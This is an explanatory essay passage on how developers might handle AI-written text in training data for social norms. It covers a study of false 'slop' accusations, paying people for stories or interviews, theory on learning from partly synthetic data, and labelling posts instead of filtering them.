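Readers often reply that a post is AI-written. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) gives developers a strong reason not to use those replies as ready-made labels. The study covers 25 million comments posted from 2023 to 2026 on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers used a language model to examine 7,500 possible accusations of AI use and analysed 300 confirmed ones in detail.

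They then compared human comments that had drawn an accusation with similar ones that had not. The prose features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human comments people accused, so the accusers were evidently reacting to something else. The researchers interpret many accusations as a way of policing who belongs in a discussion.

The share of accusations that used an insulting label also grew more than tenfold on both sites, and 94% of those labels were "slop". The use of older words for fake posts, such as "shill" and "astroturf", didn't rise similarly, so people hadn't just become more suspicious in general.

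The finding concerns human comments falsely accused of being AI-written, so it doesn't show how often accusers correctly identify AI comments. But a filter based on accusations would delete human posts for reasons unrelated to how they read. If readers are quicker to call an unpopular opinion "slop", the filter would also remove more of those opinions and make the remaining verdicts look more unanimous than they were.

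### Paying people to write

Developers can also buy human writing. A licence for an existing forum covers whatever its users posted, including AI text. Publishers whose editors know their writers can offer better assurance that a person wrote the text, but they sell more articles and books than personal stories about everyday conflicts, such as quarrels over dishes.

Commissioned stories would fill that gap. If each story cost $20, the $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays Reddit would buy three million. At 381 words each, they would total about 1.1 billion words. That is very little for pretraining, but far more than the few million tokens that changed models' behaviour in the experiments on advice and animal welfare. A developer could also choose writers from communities that Reddit hardly reaches.

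Paying people for stories doesn't guarantee that they write them themselves. University applicants are supposed to describe their own lives, yet AI-written admissions essays are widespread. A paid writer has less at stake than an applicant and more reason to finish quickly. Interviews would be safer. Someone would describe a recent conflict aloud, and an interviewer would ask follow-up questions that would be hard to answer about an invented event. Interviews would also cost more, and some people would tell an interviewer a more flattering version than they would post anonymously.

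### Learning without knowing the origin

Some theoretical work suggests that a learner could learn well without identifying AI text. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) describes training in rounds. In each round's new examples, a fraction α have answers from the previous model and the rest have correct answers, but the learner can't tell which are which. The usual approach is to choose the model that best fits all the examples.

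For estimating an average, that approach works well as long as no more than half of the new examples are synthetic. After t rounds, the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t. Above one half, it shrinks only as fast as

1 / t^(2(1 − α)).

With α at 90%, halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds, instead of twice as many.

For yes-or-no questions, the error may never disappear. Suppose the question is whether a wedding gift gives offence in a small community. The first collection contains no such wedding, and the model guesses wrong. Each later AI-written example then repeats the mistake, while each human one contradicts it. If people write at least half of the examples, the correct ones eventually equal the wrong ones in number. Otherwise, the wrong ones may always outnumber the correct ones. By a standard result on random walks, the probability of this is at least 2α −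 1, where α is the share of examples written by AI, or 20% when that share is 60%.

This threshold makes imperfect filters look more worthwhile. In the invented wedding collection, chatbots wrote 60% of the stories. A detector that caught only half of the chatbot stories would lower their share to 43%, where the error can correct itself.

Amin and colleagues also prove that better methods exist. One compares the answer in each new example with the previous model's answer. If the two differ, the example can't have come from that model, so the example's answer must be correct. The learner uses these examples to find where the model was wrong, and the error shrinks toward zero for any α below 100%.

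The proof assumes that the learner has the previous model and knows α, although α can be estimated. Real collections contain text from many companies' models, most of which a developer can't inspect. The proof also assumes that every question has one correct answer. On a forum, people disagree about who was rude, and the same chatbot may give different verdicts on different days, so a reply that disagrees with the model wasn't necessarily written by a person. The theory shows that learning from text of unknown origin is possible in principle, but it doesn't yet give developers a method for stories.

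### Labels and added examples

A developer can label doubtful posts instead of deleting them. The developer puts a line such as "Reddit, 2026, probably AI-written" in front of each text, and the model learns what kind of story tends to follow each label. Later the developer can use the label for human text when asking the model to predict what people would say.

Labelling posts instead of removing them makes a detector's mistakes less harmful, because a mislabelled human post stays in the collection. A true story that a chatbot edited also stays, so the model can still learn from the events in it. Labelling doesn't make the detector more accurate, and with 90% recall, 1.5% of the posts labelled "human" would still be AI-written. Dates are especially good labels because archives record them reliably. They could help a model distinguish the manners of 2015 from those of 2026, which would make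 old text useful without presenting it as current.

Whether labels would work for norms is uncertain. In the experiments on repeated training, models learned to keep Reddit and Wikipedia text largely separate, which is encouraging. But in Slocum and colleagues' work on synthetic documents, the credibility of the people making a claim hardly affected whether a model treated it as true. A model might produce the right style for each label and still learn what weddings are generally like from all the stories, whatever their labels.

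Adding chosen examples avoids the problem of detection, and in the study by Tice and colleagues it improved models' choices more than removing bad text did. But examples that a developer writes to teach good conduct don't show how people actually behave. Only true accounts, such as the commissioned ones, could do that.

Filtering out AI stories and adding true accounts work better together than either does alone. In the wedding collection, removing 90% of the AI stories raises the share of stories in which a gift gives offence from 48% to 81%. Adding 100 true accounts from members of the community, 90 of them describing offence, raises it to 69% alone and to 87% with the filter. However, a developer can commission accounts only of customs it knows about, while a filter also protects customs that nobody at the company has heard of.
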